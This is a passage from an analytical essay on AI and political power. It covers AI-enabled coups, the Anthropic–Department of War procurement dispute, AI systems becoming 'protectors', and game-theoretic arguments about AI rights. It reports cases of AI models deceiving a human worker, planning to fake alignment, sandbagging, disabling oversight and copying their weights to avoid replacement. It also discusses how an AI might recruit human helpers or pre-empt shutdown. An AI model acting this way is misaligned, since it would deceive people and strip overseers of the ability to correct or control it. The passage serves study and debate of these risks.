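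The Emirates came closer, since they have accepted American oversight of how they guard their chips. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that G42 announced a framework in February designed specifically to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands. But Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help decide on controls, so that they would not have "something that gets imposed". If Washington agreed, the arrangement would look more like an alliance.

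Allies may have made private concessions that went unnoticed. Britain regained its early access in October and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and Washington could have linked the two. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Britain already belonged to Pax Silica in June. The evidence of submission would be stronger if an ally dropped a technology law or refused a Chinese supplier shortly before receiving a model, while a similar ally that kept its policy did not receive one.

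### Partnership and insurance

Most of the governments whose responses are known tried to get closer to Washington and to keep other options open.

| Government | Moves towards the United States | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| France | Asked for access through trusted partners | Promised more money for French AI |
| European Union | Joined Pax Silica and sought access to Mythos | Planned more European chips, cloud computing and AI |
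| Britain | Lobbied for its testing institute and signed the November declaration | Wants to develop more technology itself |
| Australia and Singapore | Signed the November declaration | Kept working with China on AI |
| Kazakhstan | Joined Pax Silica | Joined China's organisation |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed the November declaration and asked for a say in controls | No comparable step in this episode |

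India, Israel, Japan, Qatar and South Korea also chose closer partnership by signing in November. Canada leaned away from closer partnership, if the report of Carney's remarks is accurate.

Some of this began before the June directive. The European Commission had already announced its plan for technological sovereignty when Lutnick sent his letter, and Pax Silica was six months old. Macron's promise to fund French AI is easier to connect to the directive, because he made it at the G7 as a precaution against a breakdown in cooperation. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes the episode as another boost to a European campaign already under way.

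Some of the alternatives gave allies little independence. While the European Union waited for Mythos, it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity. This made it less dependent on Anthropic but not on the US government, which days earlier had asked OpenAI to limit its next release.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. His company would benefit from this, but a second supplier outside American control would also weaken any future demand for obedience. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles Cohere's government relations, thought many governments had already reached a similar conclusion. He told Axios that they would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

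## Officials, soldiers and companies inside one state

America's allies could bargain with Washington in 2026 because they had their own laws, other suppliers and things to sell. Officials and soldiers under a dominant AI power may have nothing to bargain with except their work. That work has usually given them a lot of leverage, because rulers need soldiers to guard the palace, clerks to collect taxes and police to find their enemies. In 1989, East Germany's secret police used about 91,000 staff and even more informers to watch around 16 million people. That October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government. The security forces had prepared to stop them but let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

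Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers' dependence on other people spreads power through a society, even under a dictator, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. A leader whose AI systems fight, govern and earn money for him could seize or keep power with almost no help from other people.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

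The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has built such systems, but Davidson and his co-authors note that in 2025 many researchers thought it plausible that they would arrive within five or ten years. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each copy needed only as much computing power as a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the copies would do the work of at least 5 million people, more than twice the size of any army.

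An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's examples, a government that fears a rival power rushes to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought them.

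Human operators are currently responsible for keeping military AI within the law. Without them, the system itself would have to refuse unlawful orders, and commanders may not trust software to judge what is lawful during a war. Their worry is reasonable, because the software could refuse a lawful order by mistake.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because AI systems may eventually do most of the company's research, with few humans checking it. Each generation of systems could pass this loyalty to the next, until systems used by the armed forces had it too. There is still little evidence for this. Researchers have trained systems to hide their aims, but according to the report, this deception was basic and easy to discover. Whether it remains easy to discover depends partly on whether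 outside testers have tools as good as the company's.

Finally, a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors expect rising costs, automated research and government-led mergers to leave fewer companies at the frontier. The progress of Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI is evidence against this so far, but access can also narrow inside a single company. A chief executive could reserve the newest model for himself on security grounds. Once AI systems did the research, he would need few engineers to improve it. When their report appeared, nothing required a company to disclose what its unreleased models could do. He could use the model to design weapons in secret or hack into the army's robots. He would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

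The report recommends several safeguards:

- Developers should write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and into their contracts with governments.
- Independent experts should test whether models follow those rules and check them for hidden loyalties.
- Companies' security should bind their own senior executives as well as outsiders.
- Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest models.
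- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments should avoid merging AI development into one national project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. They have more confidence in measures that no one person can remove, such as contract terms that the technology enforces. They also hope that safeguards would stop some leaders from seeing an opportunity. That seems plausible for an opportunist, but less so for a leader who already intends to seize power.

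### Why a small inner circle stays loyal

Selectorate theory, the best-known theory of why a ruler's supporters stay loyal, comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. In this theory, the winning coalition is the group of people whose support a ruler needs, and the selectorate is the pool they come from.

A rival who wants to overthrow the ruler has to win over some of the coalition, and will promise them places in his own. But once he is in power he can choose supporters from the whole pool, and the people who helped him cannot make him keep his word. A supporter who changes sides therefore has a chance of a lasting place under the new ruler of roughly

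size of the coalition / size of the pool.

Suppose a place among the ruler's supporters is worth 100, and any ruler needs 100 supporters from a pool of 1,000. A supporter who defects has a 10 per cent chance of a place under the rival. That chance is worth 10 to him, so the rival has to pay him 90 in advance. If a ruler needs only 10 supporters, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the payment rises to 99. If a ruler needs half the pool, the payment is 50.

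Shrinking the coalition from 100 to 10 therefore makes each supporter only slightly harder to tempt away, because nine out of ten defectors would already lose their places with a coalition of 100. The value of a place can change much more. If the ruler divides the same money among 10 supporters instead of 100, each place is worth 1,000, and a rival has to pay 990 for each supporter he wants.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that a ruler who needs many supporters has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and fair courts, because private rewards would be spread too thin. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can pay them directly, which leaves everyone else worse off. If AI reduced the number of people a ruler needed, ordinary citizens could lose these public benefits long before anyone staged a coup. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the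 theory's statistical support disappeared once they accounted properly for how democratic each country was. It is therefore safer to treat the theory as an account of what supporters have to lose than as an established law about how governments behave.

The terms people can demand also depend on how easily the ruler can replace them. If only 20 engineers understood the AI systems that keep him in power, and he needed 10 of them, each would have an even chance of a place under a successor. A rival could then win one over for 50 instead of 99. These engineers could demand very good terms, at least until the systems could maintain themselves.

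### What happens to helpers when AI does their work

While a ruler is replacing human supporters with AI, he still needs officers to approve the robots, engineers to train them and officials to ignore what he is doing, so he has good reason to offer them all safety and high rank. Once the robots work, these helpers contribute very little, and his promise fails for the same reason as a protector's promise to a foreign client.

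Suppose an officer can expect 5 a year from an ordinary career, and values each year at 0.9 times the one before, so the career is worth 50 to him. The ruler offers him 10 a year for his help, which would be worth 100 if it lasted. But if AI replaces him after three years and leaves him with 1 a year, the offer is worth only about 34. He would need about six years at 10 for the offer to be worth more than his ordinary career.

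He may help anyway, like a client that cannot stay independent by refusing. If he expects the ruler to win without him and leave those who refused with nothing, he is much better off helping and getting 34.

The ruler might keep paying his former helpers, because if AI made the state many times richer, he could support a thousand of them in luxury at almost no cost to himself. But he may see them as a danger, since they know how he took power and some still have friends in the army. Even a rich former general would no longer have troops, so he would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill. Forethought expects that a new ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI systems.

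Helpers who understand this have a reason to refuse while their help is still needed. Engineers might notice that a model treats one executive's instructions differently from everyone else's. Officers might notice that the robots under their command also take orders from someone outside the normal chain. But each sees only part of what is happening, and someone who objects alone may lose their job to a more willing colleague.

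The number who have to refuse also grows as the ruler needs fewer people. Suppose he needs any 600 of his 1,000 senior officers and officials, so that he fails if 401 refuse. Once AI does half of the work, he needs only 300, and 701 would have to refuse. When he needs only ten, 991 would have to refuse. The plan will probably be easiest to recognise at that stage, when officers and officials have almost no chance of stopping it.

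Clear public rules can help people act earlier. If the law said that no one person could command more than a tenth of the army's robots, an officer who saw the president exceed that share would know that his colleagues recognised the same violation. Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what officers expect each other to do, so this shared knowledge could matter more than the legal penalty. Davidson and his co-authors think that even powerful people should support such rules now, because none of them yet knows who would end up in control.

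### Anthropic's refusal

In a 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, the American company Anthropic refused to accept two uses of AI, autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Both would reduce a government's need for soldiers and secret police. The dispute did not involve a coup or any AI system capable of one.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic that autumn to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but still would not let the department use Claude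 for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. The demand also applied to other companies, since in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

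On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

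Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that officials normally keep this designation for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and that the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

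If Hegseth was right, none of the other vendors had objected to the terms Anthropic rejected, which made Anthropic much easier to replace. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief for Anthropic, as did a group of retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services.

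This illustrates a conflict between two of Forethought's safeguards. If a government buys from several suppliers, no single company can coerce it or control its armed forces through hidden loyalties. But the government can also drop any supplier that insists on limits, so the limits will last only if several suppliers insist on them together.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

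Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". Lin thought nobody who sincerely feared sabotage would have done this. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

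The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on Anthropic's actions, not its motives.

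A central question in both cases was how much control Anthropic had over the military's version of Claude. Lin found that after delivering the model, the company could not access it, see how the department used it, or technically enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the delivered model. But the Washington majority, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which would be true of almost any AI developer.

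Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction is useful beyond this case. A government can read an open restriction before it signs the contract and decide whether to buy. A hidden loyalty is much more dangerous because the government can't do this.

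On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials gave a similar warning, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases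 since 2018.

Washington's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk remains in force. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for war. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, but they lost most of that gain by the next morning.

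### Submission, procurement or a government's authority?

The department has a strong case on who should decide how the military uses a supplier's model. Voters elect the president and Congress, not the head of Anthropic, to control the armed forces. If every supplier could forbid uses that the law allows, private companies would be making military policy. People could also die if a model refused an order during a battle. Michael also complained that many of the department's suppliers make weapons and cannot use a model whose terms forbid weapons development. He seems to be describing wider restrictions than the two Anthropic insisted on, though he may have meant the company's ordinary terms.

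*AI-Enabled Coups* also gives the department some support, although it recommends that contracts contain limits like Anthropic's. It identifies the leaders of AI companies as the most likely source of hidden loyalties in military systems. A government worried about this danger has good reason to ask how much influence a supplier keeps over the models it sells. The department did not show that Anthropic had misused its influence, and conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than others. But an official could reasonably want as few company-made restrictions as possible in a system that soldiers depend on.

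Anthropic replies that it never claimed a right to make military decisions. It wanted to decide what it would sell, and it warned about two uses for which it thought its product was unsafe. A carmaker that knew its brakes failed at high speed would be expected to say so, even to a customer legally allowed to drive fast. Anthropic probably also had a commercial interest in refusing, since its reputation for caution helps it attract staff and customers, but that does not make its warning wrong.

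Ordinary procurement politics explains much of the dispute. A large customer wanted standard terms, a supplier objected, and the customer looked for another supplier. If the department had stopped there, Anthropic would have lost at most the rest of a $200 million agreement. But the department also imposed penalties, and Anthropic gave the Washington court evidence that these could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

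The government narrowed part of what Hegseth had announced, but only after Anthropic had gone to court. Its lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This brought the designation closer to a normal purchasing decision.

The February ultimatum looks most like pressure to submit. If Anthropic had accepted it, the company would have given up control over two decisions in return for safety from a serious threat. But the department had made that threat, so under Tilly's test the offer resembles a protection racket. Applied too simply, though, the test would make every law look like a racket, since governments always threaten people who disobey. A lawful penalty differs from extortion partly because a legislature has authorised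 it and the person facing it can answer the charge before an independent judge. Lin found that the department had met neither condition. The Washington majority found the department's action lawful under a different statute.

The evidence best supports the view that the department had a legitimate claim and pursued it partly by coercion. It was entitled to ask for "all lawful uses" and to buy from another supplier. Threatening to cut the company off from customers who had nothing to do with the military is much harder to defend as procurement, whatever the full appeals court decides about the designation.

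Nobody in the dispute submitted for protection. Anthropic could refuse and survive partly because most of its potential customers were outside the defence industry and because judges could overrule the executive. A smaller company that sold mainly to the armed forces would have had far more reason to give in. It might now leave limits like Anthropic's out of its contracts without being asked, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

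Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. When the Commerce Department ordered it in June to restrict its models, the company complied within hours, although it disagreed. Congress could forbid autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, which would make the company's two conditions unnecessary. Without such a law, the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what an "all lawful uses" contract allows, often in secret.

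## An AI system as the protector

The rulers, officials and companies considered so far all use AI to gain or keep power. Authority could also pass to an AI system itself. Whether it has passed depends on who makes the final decision. If a defence ministry relies on an AI system to block cyber attacks but can overrule it, the ministry controls the system, although the ministry may be a client of the company that supplies the system. If neither the ministry nor the company can in practice reverse the system's decisions, the system is the protector and both are its clients.

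An AI system could become a protector in two ways. Governments and firms might gradually hand over their defence to AI, because only AI can protect them from other people's AI, and later find that they can't take it back. Or an AI system seeking power might offer people safety or rewards for helping it. No AI system is known to hold this kind of authority, so both are predictions, though researchers have seen some of the behaviour these predictions depend on.

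### Defences that people cannot take back

In a 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares AI defences to police cars, which the police need because criminals have cars too. Developers already need AI to repair software flaws as fast as other AI systems can find them, and she thinks the same could happen with fraud, propaganda and drones that hunt down individuals. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on AI to protect them from other countries' AI-run forces.

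Using an AI system for defence doesn't by itself give it authority, but the need to respond quickly can lead people to let it act without their approval. Suppose an AI system can block an attack on a power grid in one minute, and waiting for an engineer's approval adds ten. If attacks take an hour to spread, there is time to wait for approval. Once attackers have AI that can spread an attack in five minutes, an attack will succeed before the engineer approves a response, so the grid's operator will probably let the system act alone.

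Armies face the same pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that refusing to adopt them may look irresponsible. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that smaller wars will add to the pressure, especially in fragile states with long-running conflicts.

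*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical access to switch an AI system off, yet find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. Suppose that in the first year experienced staff could run the grid's defences without AI at an extra cost of 50 a year. If the operator learned that the system had an 8 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster costing 1,000, an expected loss of 80 a year, it would switch the system off. Ten years later the staff have left, and doing without AI would cost an extra 200 a year. The operator would now keep the system even if the yearly chance of disaster were 19 per cent, an expected loss of 190 a year.

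*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. Like Stead and Hobbs, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because societies need their work and military service. If AI takes over both, the state has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens.

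Citizens might still vote while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Anyone checking the answers might need more AI to understand them. In this account, governments can lose control even if no AI system seeks power and every system does exactly what its developers intended. They give up control because any government that refused would fall behind its rivals.

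Cotra adds that developers will probably train the AI systems of rival armies in broadly similar ways, and that this training could easily give the systems incentives to undermine human control. The American and Chinese governments might each accept an AI protector out of fear of the other. If the systems running their armed forces both had aims that the governments did not share, the systems might cooperate to disempower both governments.

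She also considers a faster version, in which automated research turns one company's lead of a few months into an enormous one. Other systems might then be unable to defend against that company's. "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", she writes. Anthropic would be the protector as long as it controlled Claude. If it lost control, its executives would need protection as much as everyone else.

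### How people could keep control

The gradual account depends on AI continuing to improve until people have little left to contribute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress. If progress levelled off while AI systems still needed people to repair machines or handle unusual cases, those people would keep some leverage.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so institutions can outlast a government's need for tax revenue. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, police and officials, and advanced AI could fill those roles too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that AI might strengthen institutions by improving records and reducing corruption, if it helps people supervise the government rather than replacing them.

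The most practical safeguard is to keep an alternative to the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested plans for switching over. In the grid example, paying some experienced engineers to practise would keep the cost of going without AI close to 50. A firm under pressure to cut costs may see these engineers as a waste of money, so governments would probably have to require firms to keep them.

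Fallbacks are harder to maintain in an arms race. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their forces. If both sides' weapons wait ten minutes for an officer, the delay puts neither side at a disadvantage. But inspectors would struggle to verify such an agreement, because a software update could remove the officer's role in seconds.

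Cotra's Planned Obsolescence essay proposes requiring AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this. Outside inspectors would have to verify that companies follow both rules. Selling every model would stop a company from keeping the best defences for itself, but it could also give attackers better tools. Training a model to obey the law helps only if the training works, since an army might still trust a model that only appeared law-abiding.

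### Offers to human helpers

An AI system that sought power before it had robots would need people to rent servers, sign contracts and move equipment. Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention such deals in passing in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A system whose owner planned to replace it might try to move to a competitor in return for computing resources or a little freedom. It might also gain resources by making promises.

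A company losing the AI race might accept such an offer, as might a government losing a war. A person with a fatal illness might help in return for a cure. Others might help because they expect the system to win anyway, or because they trust it more than their own government. Some helpers might not know they are dealing with an AI system.

The formula for joining a leader applies here too. With the original payoffs, a party joined if it thought the leader had more than a 43 per cent chance of winning. Suppose a technician thinks an AI system has only a one in ten chance of keeping its promise, and that he will get nothing if it doesn't. Helping a system that wins is then worth 4 to him on average instead of 40, and he should help only if its chance of winning is above about 88 per cent.

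Paying him in advance removes much of this difficulty. If the system pays him 35 before he does anything, he gets 39 instead of 0 if it wins and 85 instead of 80 if it fails, so helping is better for him in either case. He might do better still by taking the money and reporting the system to the police. The AI system therefore has a commitment problem too, and would probably ask first for small favours or for help that looked innocent.

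A promise of protection is much harder to trust than a payment, because the helper needs the system to keep its promise when it no longer needs him. He has no reliable way to check its aims, and its good behaviour would be no better evidence of them than a human protector's. Even a sincere promise might not last if the system's developers retrained it or a later version replaced it.

Experiments give some reason for this distrust. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 falsely claimed to be blind. They also describe CICERO, a system that is better than the average human at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and conquest. It drew human players into alliances and then broke them. Betrayal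 is a normal part of Diplomacy, so CICERO's conduct is weak evidence about how AI would behave elsewhere, but it shows that a system can win people's trust and exploit it.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal. The model's written reasoning included a plan to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed all its evaluations. The experiment shows that a system with such a goal could try to hide it from testers, but not that such goals arise by themselves, because the researchers had planted this one. In other tests, researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models then deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy their own parameters to outside servers.

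Some people may also be ready to take orders from AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority. Some appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Signs of this dependence became more common over time in user feedback, although the researchers could not say why. These users wanted advice about their own lives, which is very different from helping an AI system take power. No source discussed here records an AI system offering people protection in return for obedience.

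### Why people and AI might attack each other

Most of Salib and Goldstein's article is about how people and AI could avoid fighting. Their model has two players, humanity and an AI system. The AI has goals that people do not share, can anticipate what people will do, and is moderately powerful, meaning it could either defeat humanity or lose. Each player either attacks the other or leaves it alone. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

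| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000 each | Humanity 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humanity leaves AI alone | Humanity 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI system attacks, humanity gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the system holds back, humanity gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humanity does better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI system. So they both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

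An "attack" by humanity includes switching the system off or retraining it, which software companies routinely do to their products. Salib and Goldstein argue that if a system shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The law treats the system as property, so courts and police would take the company's side. The system could expect this and try to disempower people before they acted.

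The result depends heavily on the reward for a surprise attack. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, each player would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### What contracts could change

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would help much. The right would stop people from replacing the system when they wanted to, so the system would expect them to withdraw it.

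"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People could then promise an AI system some computing power in exchange for, say, a new vaccine. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. In the paper's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack, and the two can go on trading.

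This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. If the players value future trades less, more trades won't always make up the difference, though Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. If each trade counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 30. If the discount applies to each year instead, trade beats a surprise attack when trades come quickly enough to be worth more than 500 a year, which takes about 167 trades a year. This is the same condition that decided whether a human protector would keep its promises, with 500 as the yearly contribution and 5,000 as the gain from betrayal.

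Contracts also leave both sides with a reason to worry, because each does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack, even though trade is best if both cooperate. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights while AI systems are still weak, as evidence that people intend to cooperate.

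The evidence that trade prevents violence comes entirely from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these studies had similar needs and abilities, and neither could do without the other as completely as an advanced AI system might do without people.

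### Many groups of people and many AI systems

Humanity doesn't make decisions as a single group. One company could switch off an AI system while a rival hid a copy of it, and one government could honour a contract that another ignored. Suppose an AI system deals with 50 companies and governments, any of which could do it serious damage, and each is 98 per cent likely to leave it alone. The chance that all 50 leave it alone is about 36 per cent. If trade were worth 6,000, that chance would be too low for the system to risk peace.

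Salib and Goldstein reply that scholars often treat a whole state as a single player. They think AI systems may also act as a single player, because copies with the same goals could coordinate. They add that the first very capable system might discourage investment in others, but this is doubtful when several leading companies are only a few months apart.

People might be safer if there were several AI systems with different goals. One system could expose another's plans, and clients could compare what each protector demanded. But the systems might also join forces against people, as in Cotra's example of the two armies. A group of people could also side with an AI system against everyone else. The two-player model leaves out this possibility, but an AI system would make an offer to human helpers in order to bring it about.

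### What people would have to trade

Contracts protect people only while an AI system gains more from trading with them than from taking what they have. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even after AI is better than people at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its machines, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

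The argument fails if the AI system is short of something people need to survive. If it were short of energy, for example, the energy needed to keep people alive might be worth more to it than all their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the energy and let people starve. A system powerful enough to win with almost no losses would also have no reason to honour contracts.

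People might still be able to make an attack less worthwhile than trade. Suppose an AI system would get 4,000 from trade and 5,000 from an attack, but people have a 25 per cent chance of destroying everything of value to it. An attack is then worth 3,750 on average, which is less than trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency switch that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AI systems more than people. But if a government had already handed its defence to an AI system, that system might also be guarding the switch.

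Contracts could increase the danger if an AI system used its earnings to become too powerful to defeat. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human supervision, buy weapons or invest in political influence. They expect the rights to do more good than harm, mainly because in their model conflict is almost certain without those rights. If people could reliably control AI systems without granting the rights, the case for helping the systems become rich would be much weaker.

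### How an AI protector would differ from a human one

A human ruler needs food and breathable air, and usually has relatives who need them too, so clients can be fairly sure that even a selfish ruler won't destroy everything people depend on. They can't assume this about an AI system. But investigators can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times, which they can't do with a president. The experiment with the planted goal shows why a perfect score on such tests still might not reassure them.

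Human rulers die, and their clients can hope for better terms from a successor. An AI protector could last indefinitely. This might make it more reliable while it still needed its clients, because it would have more future trade to lose. In the earlier example, a human protector kept its promise only if the client contributed at least 5 a year. If an AI protector valued each year at 0.99 times the previous one, instead of 0.9, a contribution of 0.5 a year would be enough. A client that contributed nothing would be no safer, and could not count on the protector dying.

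Like past rulers, an AI protector would at first need people to run power stations and chip factories, but it might eventually need none. A human ruler with an army of robots could need almost no one else, so these two kinds of rule may differ less from each other than either does from any past government.

Removing an AI protector could be very easy or impossible. A company can normally switch off a model in minutes, whereas removing a president may take an election or a revolution. But once a system had copied itself widely, or hospitals and armies could not work without it, people might be unable to remove it and survive. Davidson's proposed AI that refuses to crush other countries would work only if it were this hard to remove. Even those who think rule by a friendly AI might be acceptable would have to be sure it was friendly before losing the ability to switch it off.

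## Whether a dominant protector is worth accepting

Some writers would accept a dominant protector in spite of these dangers, because they expect a world without one to be worse. Their argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI may let small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Only a power able to watch and stop everyone could prevent this.
3. Life under such a power would be better than living with the danger.

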